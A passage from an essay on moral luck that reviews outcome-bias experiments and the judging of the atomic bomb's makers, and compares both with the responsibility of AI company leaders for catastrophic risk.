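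In the last experiment, the result outweighed good evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which was a sign that the deck was bad, but not after a red one. Even so, of the 29 students whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let that person decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

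Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, although all seven had done so. Researchers later repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found larger effects, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations.

These ratings are about how well someone decided, and letting the result affect them is hard to defend when the odds are known. But believers in resultant luck think a person can deserve more blame than someone else without having decided any worse. Baron and Hershey deliberately avoided asking about responsibility, because they thought it could make sense to punish people more for worse results. So their experiments show that people misjudge the quality of decisions, but not that it would be a mistake to blame B's leaders more.

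### Wrongness, blame and punishment

In 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared several kinds of moral judgment. According to Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), he found that results strongly affected how much people blamed and punished someone, but only marginally affected whether they thought the act was wrong or permissible. Cushman's explanation is that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what the person believed and wanted, while blame and punishment also depend on the harm they caused. If he is right, many people would say that A's and B's leaders did the same wrong but that B's leaders deserve more blame and a heavier punishment.

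Not every experiment has found this pattern. In 2009, Francesca Gino and colleagues found that results affected judgments of how unethical an act was about as much as they affected blame and punishment. Kneer and Machery themselves found that judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness, and that only judgments of punishment differed.

### One case or two

Kneer and Machery tested both whether results affect people's judgments and whether people think, after comparing A and B, that B's leaders deserve more blame. Most earlier studies of moral luck could test only the first question, because they gave each participant only one ending.

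Their first story is close to Nagel's example of the parent and the bath. Anna is filling a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub, believes that he will, and leaves for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In the second story, John and Frank are toymakers who buy paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and neither has it tested. John's paint contains lead and three children die, while Frank's is clean.

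Some participants read about only one person, and others read about both and rated them together. The table gives the size of the outcome's effect, in standard deviations, for the first group, and the share of the second group who gave both people the same rating.

| Judgment | Bath, one case (196 people) | Paint, one case (254) | Bath, rated both the same (95) | Paint, rated both the same (320) |
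|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.36 | 89% | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 0.33 | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | not significant | not significant | 96% | 90% |
| Deserved punishment | 0.79 | 1.07 | 64% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery got similar results when they asked people to compare the cases directly. Of 89 people who read both bath stories, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment. Among another 121 people, who hadn't read a story first, about three quarters agreed with the general principle that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy, whatever happens by chance.

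People may judge a decision inconsistently even after seeing both endings, unless they compare them. In Baron and Hershey's first four experiments, each participant judged both the success and the failure, but at widely separated points in the questionnaire. In the first experiment, participants rated the two cases differently in slightly more than half of the pairs. They were rating the quality of thinking, so the two sets of experiments aren't strictly comparable. But a person who reads about A in the spring and B in the autumn would probably judge them less consistently than someone who considers them together.

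### Why Anna seems more negligent

To find out why the outcome matters to people who see only one case, Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one of the two bath stories. Participants judged either how wrong the mother's act was or how much punishment she deserved, then answered questions about what she knew and how likely an accident had been. Those who read about Anna and those who read about Beth gave similar answers about what the mother had known and believed. But Anna's readers put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for Beth's. They also thought Anna was more negligent, agreeing more strongly that she *should* have believed an accident was highly probable.

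The toymaker story gave a similar result for blame. Kneer and Machery tested whether John's bad luck still affected the ratings after controlling for how likely people thought the lead was and how negligent they thought he had been. The effect on blame and wrongness was no longer statistically significant, but a substantial effect on punishment remained.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the extra blame is a performance error, a mistake people wouldn't endorse on reflection. They compare it to hearing "The horse raced past the barn fell" as ungrammatical, when it is a grammatical sentence meaning that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. They also consider a kinder interpretation, that people reasonably treat a death as evidence that the risk was high. Neither story stated the odds, so participants had some excuse for inferring them from the result.

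Hindsight may not explain all of the extra blame. The evidence about blame comes only from the toymaker study, because the larger bath study measured only judgments of wrongness and punishment. In both studies, participants gave their moral verdicts before estimating the odds, so some may have raised their estimates to justify those verdicts. Baron and Hershey's participants rated decisions by their results even when they knew the odds, although they were not rating blame.

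Another explanation, which Liane Young and colleagues proposed in 2010, is that people partly blame the unlucky person for having had a false belief. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) describes their version of the bath story, in which a father called Mitch expects his son to stay out of the tub. People blamed Mitch more if he was wrong about this than if he was right, even when the boy was happily enjoying his bath. Kneer and Machery reply that many negligent people never had a belief about the danger. B's leaders did have one, but the disaster doesn't show that their estimate of a one-in-ten chance was false. The explanation would apply better to a leader who had sincerely told everyone that her system was safe.

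### What the findings mean for moral luck

Kneer and Machery think their results largely dissolve the philosophical puzzle, because most people who compare Anna and Beth judge them as the Control Principle requires. The results also weaken Darren Domsky's objection that we judge people who cause more harm to be more blameworthy. Domsky and the psychologist Heather Lench worked on two studies in which, by Kneer and Machery's count, 85% and 63% of participants rejected that view as a general principle.

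But the wording of the questions may have made equal ratings more likely. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was *for leaving her son alone*, which Beth did too. A participant who thought Anna was also blameworthy for her son's death had no way to say so. Hartman and others who believe in resultant luck say that the death belongs to a person's moral record. They could accept the equal ratings and ask for a different question.

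The answers might also depend on wording, since Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings that results sway people more when the question uses "blame" instead of "blameworthy". This fits the distinction between the blame people deserve and the blame they receive. Participants may think that Anna deserves no more blame than Beth and still be angrier with Anna.

The minority who treat the two differently can't be dismissed as careless either, at least on punishment, where they made up 36% of participants in the bath study and 45% in the toymaker study. Some may want heavier punishment to deter others, even if they think the two are equally blameworthy. Others may believe in moral luck. The studies also do little to weaken Michael Moore's argument, because it relies on the guilt people feel when they have caused harm, and participants don't feel that guilt when they rate a fictional mother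 on a seven-point scale.

Surveys can't show whether B's leaders deserve more blame, because the minority could be right. The findings matter to the philosophical dispute mainly because some of its arguments start from what people ordinarily think. Anyone who argues that B's leaders must be more blameworthy because nearly everyone would think so needs to explain why most people stop making that judgment about Anna when they think about Beth.

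These experiments were about physicians, gamblers, parents and toymakers, and Kneer and Machery's participants were Americans recruited online. People might judge an AI company differently. They may be quicker to suspect a rich company of carelessness than a mother, and a million deaths might make them less willing to compare the lucky and unlucky cases calmly.

### History gives only one ending

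People rarely get to compare cases like A and B, even if they would judge the two equally when they did. Kneer and Machery point out that everyday moral and legal judgment is like the version of their experiment in which each participant reads only one story. A court that tried B's leaders would hear about B's launch, the warnings and the deaths, but probably not about another laboratory that had the same evidence and took the same precautions, and where nobody died.

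Someone judging a decision can try to imagine the outcome that didn't happen. Kneer and Machery asked 140 people to imagine two endings for the same toymaker, one in which children died and one in which nobody was harmed, and most gave the same ratings for both. In an experiment by Lench and colleagues, a man threw a brick from a bridge onto a freeway without being able to see where it would land. People recommended a milder punishment after they imagined how nobody might have been hurt. Imagining another outcome looks more promising than telling people to ignore the result, which made little difference in Fischhoff's experiments.

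But a judge who imagines another ending still doesn't know how likely it was. A vivid picture of a million deaths might make A's launch look more reckless than it was, and a picture of B's system working perfectly might make B's look safer. The judge needs to know the odds as they stood before the launch, and can't rely on the leaders' memories for them. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't. So A's leaders could sincerely remember accepting a risk much smaller than one in ten.

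## How the makers of the atomic bomb have been judged

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb wrote down what they expected before anyone used it, so we can judge them without relying on their later memories. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that made the first nuclear weapons with British and Canadian help. American aircrews dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Estimates of the death toll range from roughly 100,000 to over 200,000, according to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025).

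The bombs worked as their makers intended, so it wasn't bad luck that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki died. The scientists couldn't control whether Japan would then surrender, or whether other countries would build bombs and use them. Any resultant moral luck would have to come from those later events. But verdicts on the scientists can also change because people learn more about the decision or come to hold different values, and neither involves luck in results.

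### What the scientists could know

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this fear the main motivation for the American effort. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished the report, a memorandum to the government, on 11 June, five weeks before the first test.

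The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and their government would have had no scruples about using a bomb. But it was mistaken, since Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project by 1942, according to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*. We shouldn't hold the mistake against the scientists who built the atomic bomb, but we can ask what they did when they found out. At least one of them learned the truth late in 1944, while Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" until the last day of the war in Europe. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, nobody could cite a German bomb as a reason to continue, but the work went on as fast as before.

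The bomb's makers also could not know whether it would end the war with Japan. Franck and colleagues doubted that it would, because the first bombs would be fairly small and ordinary bombing would already have burned most of Japan's major cities. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had also declared war on it in that time, and historians disagree about which mattered more.

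The Franck Report was more accurate about the arms race. It said other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. According to Physics Today, President Truman announced the first Soviet test on 23 September 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report's main argument against a surprise atomic attack on Japan applied whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, the attack would destroy the trust they needed. If they couldn't, it would start the arms race sooner, and the United States would do better to delay the race for the five or six years it needed to build a large stockpile. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island instead.

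This argument was incomplete, since the committee still had to weigh those dangers against the lives that a quick victory might save, and it claimed only that the dangers might be greater. Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, later came to doubt that secrecy would have gained much time, because the Soviets had known about the American work all along. He didn't know that in 1945, so it doesn't make his reasoning then any worse.

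### Leaving, protesting and staying

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project from Britain, left before anyone had tested a bomb. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes, he explained that he had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb by threatening to retaliate with their own. He never imagined that they would drop it, even on Germany.

In *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the article, he describes how he lost this reason for staying. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was unhappy but, as he says in a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, kept working because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and on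 Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

We can judge his decision without knowing what happened at Hiroshima. He joined for one main reason and left when it no longer applied. He had some luck in his circumstances, though, since he heard Groves's remark only because he was living with James Chadwick, the leading British scientist at Los Alamos, and Groves often came to dinner.

Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. Curiosity and ambition were poor reasons to help build such a weapon, however things turned out. The argument about American lives was better, but we should judge it by how likely a quick surrender seemed at the time.

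Rotblat's departure could hardly have persuaded anyone to follow him, because security officers, who had wrongly suspected him of spying, insisted that he keep his reasons secret. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had worked on the bomb but left seven months before its first use, so believers in resultant luck have to decide whether the deaths at Hiroshima count against him at all. He didn't claim to be better than those who stayed. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

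Szilard, who had helped start the American programme, tried to stop the government from using the bomb without warning. On 17 July he wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which 69 others signed. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. They didn't rule out using it, and neither did Franck's committee, which thought the United States might use it against Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved.

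Truman never saw the petition. In a short story from the late 1940s, Szilard imagined that the Soviet Union had won a world war and put him on trial. The Russian prosecutor rejects the petition as a defence because Szilard sent it through Groves and should have known that Groves would never pass it on. This kind of criticism is fair because it concerns what Szilard could have foreseen, but it would be unfair to give him no credit merely because he failed.

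J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and stayed until the end of the war. According to Nautilus, he helped plan how to deploy the bomb for maximum destruction and didn't speak out against its use until afterwards. In October 1945 he called it "an evil thing", and in a lecture two years later he said that physicists had "known sin". In 1949 he opposed building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which he considered a weapon of genocide.

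Oppenheimer may have felt agent-regret, but "sin" suggests guilt. If he was guilty, it was for what he decided before August 1945, when he already knew roughly what the bomb would do to a city. His later remorse may be to his credit, but it can't show that he acted reluctantly.

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear work, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The government vacated that decision in December 2022. Jennifer Granholm said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own rules, and that more evidence of bias had since emerged. This change of verdict had nothing to do with luck in results. The commission had been deciding whether to trust Oppenheimer with secrets, and neither decision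 was about how much he was to blame for Hiroshima.

### If Germany had bombed Rochester and Buffalo

In a 1960 interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, Szilard imagined that Germany had developed two atomic bombs before the United States had any, dropped them on Rochester and Buffalo, run out of bombs and lost the war. He thought nobody could doubt that the Americans would then have called the bombings a war crime, sentenced the Germans responsible to death at Nuremberg and hanged them. He didn't say whether those Germans would be ministers, aircrews or physicists. If they included physicists, the example would apply to people like Szilard himself.

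The example looks like the case of laboratories A and B, where similar acts had different results and received opposite verdicts. But it differs from what really happened in at least three ways: who won the war, what the bombs achieved, and what each side was fighting for. We can vary these one at a time to see which matters.

Suppose first that the bombs frighten America into surrendering and Germany wins. Nobody hangs the Germans responsible for the bombs, and German schoolchildren are taught to regard them as heroes. Hardly any of us would conclude that they deserved less blame because they won. Victory has changed only the blame they receive, which is why we can recognise this victors' justice as unjust.

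Changing only what the bombs achieved in the real war gives a much better test for resultant luck than Szilard's variation does. In this version, Truman has the same evidence and makes the same decision, but Japan fights on after Nagasaki. The Americans invade and win, but hundreds of thousands more people die. Many Americans might say that Truman and Oppenheimer would then deserve more blame for the people killed at Hiroshima, because the usual defence of the bombings is that they shortened the war. A defender of the Control Principle would say that this was never a good defence. If Truman had a defence, it was that he had good reason to *expect* the bombs to shorten the war, and he would have had the same reason if they had failed.

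When Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima, he said that America had spent two billion dollars on "the greatest scientific gamble in history" and won. Szilard was offended and concluded that the president didn't understand what was involved. The gamble Truman described was on whether the science would work. Winning it meant that he hadn't wasted the money, but it couldn't show that he was right to drop the bomb on a city.

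The remaining difference is what each side was fighting for. Nazi Germany was fighting a war of conquest and murdering millions of people, while the United States was fighting a country that had attacked it. Suppose instead that America had invaded a peaceful, democratic Germany, which bombed Rochester and Buffalo to drive the invaders out. We would probably judge those Germans less harshly than the Nazis, even if they also lost the war. So the cause affects our judgment, but it isn't luck in results, because governments choose what they fight for. Whether a physicist is born in Germany or America is a matter of luck, but this is luck in circumstances.

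A good cause doesn't settle whether bombing a city is permissible, because the children of Hiroshima were no more responsible for the war than the children of Buffalo would have been. Truman seems to have accepted part of this, since he wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one", and not women and children. He either misunderstood what his forces were about to do or was deceiving himself.

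Szilard himself concluded that governments in a crisis act from expediency and give very little weight to morality, and that America was no exception. Victors' justice and the difference between the two sides' causes seem to explain most of the contrast he described, so his example gives little support to the idea that winning made the Americans less blameworthy.

### The German physicists

Germany's physicists never produced a bomb, and some of them later treated this as a moral achievement. The British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 (Gottstein, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945*, 2016). British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations. The prisoners included Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's uranium project, and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of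 fission.

A British officer told Hahn about Hiroshima shortly before dinner on 6 August. According to the officer's report, which Physics Today reprints, Hahn was shattered and felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, because his discovery of fission had made the bomb possible. He needed a good deal of alcohol to calm down. This is a clear case of agent-regret, since Hahn had no part in building or dropping the American bomb and seems to have done nothing wrong by discovering fission.

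The others didn't believe the news at first. In the transcript in German History in Documents and Images, Heisenberg says he doesn't believe a word of it. Hahn had thought a bomb would be impossible for another twenty years, while Kurt Diebner, who had managed the project for the army, says they always thought one would take them two years.

The scientists soon began to explain why they had failed. According to an excerpt from the American Institute of Physics, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, told them "we must admit that we did not want to succeed". Heisenberg said he had been sure they could build a uranium "engine" (a reactor) but had never thought they would make a bomb, and had been glad of it. Karl Wirtz, another physicist, thought it characteristic that the Germans had made the discovery and not used it, while the Americans had used it.

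These remarks contain the beginnings of what historians call the *Lesart*, German for "version". Its most extreme form is the claim that German scientists were morally superior to the Americans because they had chosen not to work on a bomb. The journalist Robert Jungk endorsed this claim in a 1956 bestseller, after interviewing Heisenberg and Weizsäcker. He later admitted that they had misled him, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

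Historians and physicists still disagree about what Heisenberg was doing. Gottstein argues that the army drafted him to find out whether fission had military uses. Heisenberg concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too much time and industry to build during the war, and the government dropped the idea in 1942. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, went further. In passages quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Bethe took Heisenberg's lectures at Farm Hall on how the American bomb might work as proof that Heisenberg hadn't worked on one. Walker (2014), in *Eine Waffenschmiede*, is less forgiving. He says the common description of Heisenberg's institute as a "weapons forge" isn't false but is incomplete, since the army took over the institute to study both the economic and the military uses of fission.

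The kind of luck the Germans had depends on which history is right. If they deliberately held back, they weren't simply lucky, and they deserve credit for taking a risk under a murderous regime. If they tried to build a bomb for Hitler and failed, they resemble the gunman whose victim trips as the bullet arrives, and on the Control Principle they are as blameworthy as if they had succeeded. If Gottstein is right that a bomb was impracticable, they never had to decide whether to give Hitler one. In that case they were lucky in their circumstances, like the man whose employer sent him to Argentina before he could become a Nazi officer.

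Heisenberg's words fit the last of these best. He was glad that the work was on a reactor, but being glad not to face a choice isn't the same as refusing to build a bomb. Bethe's evidence doesn't establish a refusal either, since someone could have stayed away from bomb work simply because he thought a bomb couldn't be finished in time. In 1948 letters to Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who had led the Allied investigation of the German project, Heisenberg denied that he had misunderstood the physics of the bomb, but he didn't try to defend his moral position.

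Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the same institute, did face a choice. According to The New York Review of Books, the army told him in 1939 to do war work or leave the country, and he left. His refusal would be to his credit no matter what the German project had produced.

Because Germany failed to build a bomb, Heisenberg and his colleagues were not responsible for any deaths from one. But this gave them no grounds for feeling superior to Rotblat, who gave up his place at Los Alamos, or to Szilard, who argued against the atomic attack on Japan before it happened. Heisenberg once told his wife that the victor always writes history, but for some years Jungk's readers got the German physicists' version.

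### What Americans have said about the bombings

Polls can show whether opinion about the bombings changed when their consequences did. In August 1945 Gallup asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" In later polls it first reminded people of the bombings, then asked whether, "looking back", they would "approve or disapprove of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities in 1945". Gallup (2005) gives both wordings and the poll results up to that year.

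Pew Research Center (2025) gave people a similar reminder but asked whether using the bomb on Japanese cities in 1945 was "justified" or "not justified".

| Poll | Approve, or justified | Disapprove, or not justified | No opinion, or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Gallup, July 1990 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Gallup, November 1991 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Gallup, December 1994 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
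| Gallup, July 1995 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Gallup, July 2005 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Pew, February 2015 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Pew, June 2025 | 35% | 31% | 33% |

Much of the drop from 56% to 35% in the share who thought the bombings were justified may be due to a change in method. In 2015 Pew interviewed people by telephone and didn't offer "not sure" as an answer. In 2025 it surveyed 2,514 people, mostly online, and offered "not sure", which a third of them chose. The share who thought the bombings weren't justified also fell slightly. Among people who took a side, the share who thought they were justified was 89% in 1945, 62% in 2015 and 53% in 2025, so there may still have been a real decline since 2015.

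Pollsters have also asked people what they would have done in Truman's place. Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) describes a survey from September 1945 in which 44% of Americans said they would have bombed one city at a time and 23% would have wiped out cities in general. Another 26% would have dropped the bomb where there were no people, and 4% wouldn't have used it. In 1995 half of Americans told Gallup they would have tried some other way to make Japan surrender, and 44% would have used the bombs. But 59% approved of the bombings that year, so some people apparently approved of a decision they wouldn't have made.

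### Results, evidence and values

In the first poll, in 1945, Americans may have approved of the bombings because the war had ended, which would mean they judged the decision by its result. But it isn't clear whether most respondents knew that the war had ended, because Gallup has published two different dates for the poll. Gallup's 2005 article dates it to 10–15 August, when most respondents would have answered before Japan announced its surrender, although they may have heard that Japan had offered to negotiate. Another Gallup article dates it to 24–29 August and suggests that the surrender explains the high approval.

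The same Gallup article gives the clearest sign that opinion followed results. In August 1945, 69% of Americans called the development of the bomb a "good thing" and 17% a "bad thing". By 1998, after the Soviet bomb, the hydrogen bomb and four decades of Cold War, 36% called it good and 61% called it bad. The question about development is closer to what the scientists did, because they developed the bomb but didn't order its use. But it is still about an outcome. Someone can believe the world would be better off without nuclear weapons and still think Oppenheimer had good reasons to build one in 1943.

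People also seem to judge the decision to use the bombs separately from its outcomes. In 2025, 69% of Americans told Pew that nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, more than twice the share who said the bombings weren't justified, although different halves of the sample answered the two questions. In 2005, 80% of Americans believed that the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57% approved of using them, so at least 23% held that belief and still didn't approve.

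Some of the decline in approval since 1945 may be due to new evidence about the decision. Most Americans didn't know about Franck's proposal for a demonstration until the government released the report in 1946. A 1963 newspaper article, *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, reported that the scientists' petitions had never reached Truman, and a historian published Truman's diary in 1980. Someone who learns that officials had been presented with a serious alternative may reasonably judge them more harshly without believing in moral luck.

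John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, a 1946 account of six survivors, is harder to classify. Szilard recalled that it made a very great impression on Americans. Its readers learned more about a result that hadn't changed since August 1945. A believer in resultant luck could say that readers now understood how much harm the bombing had done, and so how much blame it deserved. An opponent could say that readers now understood what kind of act dropping such a bomb on a city was, which Truman's advisers could have worked out in advance.

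Values may have changed too. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has written of "the general delegitimation of nuclear weapons", and others have cited the polls as evidence of a growing taboo. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, rejects this reading. In its survey, most Americans still supported the attacks but wished the government had explored other strategies. They also preferred whatever was necessary to win the war and save American lives. In 1995, half of respondents said they would have tried some other way, which fits this interpretation as well as it fits a taboo.

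Different groups judge the bombings very differently, even though the outcome they are judging is the same. In 2025, 51% of men and 20% of women thought the bombings were justified, as did 48% of people aged 65 or over and 27% of those under 30. In 2015, 56% of people in the United States thought so, compared with 14% in Japan. These groups may differ in their values, their loyalties or what they learned at school. The polls don't show resultant luck in public opinion, because none of them measures whether new results alone change how blameworthy people think the scientists are.

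### A result that isn't final

The full consequences of building the bomb aren't known yet. The scientists who signed Szilard's petition warned that a nation which set the precedent of using atomic bombs might be responsible for "opening the door to an era of devastation", and that era could still come. Nine countries probably have nuclear weapons, and Pew Research Center reports that global stockpiles may soon start growing again.

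Suppose a nuclear war in 2060 kills a billion people. If results affect blameworthiness however late they come, Oppenheimer, who died in 1967, will deserve more blame in 2061 than he does now. A believer in resultant luck could avoid this conclusion by saying that later leaders are responsible for what they do with the weapons they choose to build. But scientists on the Manhattan Project predicted in writing that other nations would build bombs and that an arms race would follow. If people are answerable for the foreseeable results of the risks they take, it is hard to exclude that arms race.

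It isn't even clear which results count in the scientists' favor and which count against them. Szilard thought the attack on Hiroshima had ruined the best chance of getting rid of atomic bombs, but had also delayed the hydrogen bomb by about five years, because many physicists no longer wanted to work on weapons. Others might argue that the memory of Hiroshima has made leaders more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Someone who judges the scientists by what they knew in 1945 doesn't have to weigh these results.

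### Whether AI builders are in the same position

A columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued in 2026 that the Manhattan Project and the development of AI are "polar opposites". The American government started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards, while private companies started and paid for AI without such oversight. The columnist adds that the wartime government was trying to avoid an invasion that could have caused millions of casualties, whereas AI companies are competing for the most lucrative stock-market listing.

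An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, argues instead that many of the supposed differences are overstated, and that the atomic scientists had considerable influence and therefore a profound moral responsibility. It acknowledges the size of the fortunes involved, reporting that Anthropic had recently gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its founders and employees held $433 billion of wealth at the end of the first day of trading.

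Government control changes who is responsible for what. Oppenheimer could say that President Truman had made the final decision to use the bomb, while the leaders of an AI company may both build a system and decide whether to release it. The company's researchers are more like Szilard, who could object to the bomb's use but did not get to decide.

But government control didn't make the decision well informed. The Mint columnist says the government understood exactly what it was dealing with, while Szilard thought Truman didn't understand it at all. Groves kept the scientists' petition from the president, and military censors inked out a sentence of the Franck Report. If a government took over AI development, researchers might have even less chance than they have now of getting their warnings to the people in charge.

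The war gives the atomic scientists a better excuse, but only for part of what they did. Most of them joined because they feared Germany, not to avoid an invasion of Japan, and that reason had gone months before Hiroshima. Nautilus compares their race with the one that AI companies believe they are in, against each other and against China. The AI companies' rivals certainly exist, unlike the German bomb, so in one respect their fear has a firmer basis. But a leader who says that she is building AI only because of her rivals should be prepared to stop, as Rotblat did, if they drop out. Sam Altman didn't promise to stop when an interviewer asked whether he would press a button that paused all the companies at once. He said that they would need "things like antitrust exemptions" before such discussions could begin, and he may be right about the law.

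Private profit can make the decision to launch more blameworthy by giving the leaders a worse motive, even if the precautions are the same and the launch is no more dangerous. It also gives them an incentive to believe that their system is safe. But not everyone who stands to gain is motivated by money. Nautilus reported that Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would destroy his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives.

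AI's builders are harder to excuse because of their own estimates of the risk. According to the Mint columnist, only a few of the atomic scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, while *all* of AI's inventors and leaders admit that AI may cause a physical disaster. "All" is probably too strong, given how little Yann LeCun worries about extinction, but many of them do say so. Common Dreams quotes Altman as saying in 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". He may have been joking, but if he meant it, he had less excuse than a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler.

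The atomic scientists built a weapon that was meant to destroy cities, and it did. AI builders hope that their systems will cure diseases, so a catastrophe would be a failure of their project. Neither writer discusses this difference, which may be the most important one. It makes Hiroshima a poor comparison for the disaster at laboratory B. The nuclear arms race is a better comparison, because scientists on the Manhattan Project saw it coming, didn't want it, and helped to make the weapon that started it.

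## What survival shows, and what if no one survives to judge

In 1942 some of the makers of the atomic bomb worried about something worse than an arms race. They feared that a single explosion might start nuclear reactions in the air, which would spread around the world and kill everyone. They correctly concluded that this wouldn't happen. But in 1954 American scientists were badly wrong about how large a hydrogen-bomb explosion would be.

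### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Edward Teller raised the danger at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley. Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Oppenheimer and Compton decided they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low, and Emil Konopinski later worked on the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

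Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in LA-602, a classified Los Alamos report of 1946. Nuclear burning can spread through air only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it. The reaction that worried them most was a collision between two nitrogen nuclei, which can rearrange themselves into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Some of that energy heats other nuclei, which may then react too. But some goes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The three scientists compared the two rates:

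safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, calculated the ratio of the energy that burning air would lose to the energy that fusion would produce. The air can keep burning only if this ratio falls below 1. The report found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the most pessimistic calculation assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. The report still called for further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

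LA-602 came a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Before the test, the physicists had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's earlier work but no measurements of the reaction, so according to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody could call ignition impossible. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists had to extrapolate further from what they knew. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction in the 1950s and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

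When Horgan interviewed Bethe in 1991 for what became *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain before Trinity. His only worry that morning was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. People often remember having been surer than they were, but Bethe (1946) was already writing in a public article the year after the test that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins".

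One of Bethe's arguments relied on evidence from stars rather than measurements of nitrogen. A bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements in air are also abundant in stars, so if they reacted easily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were partly theoretical. Soon after the war, he was more cautious before a Senate committee, saying that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

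### Three in a million

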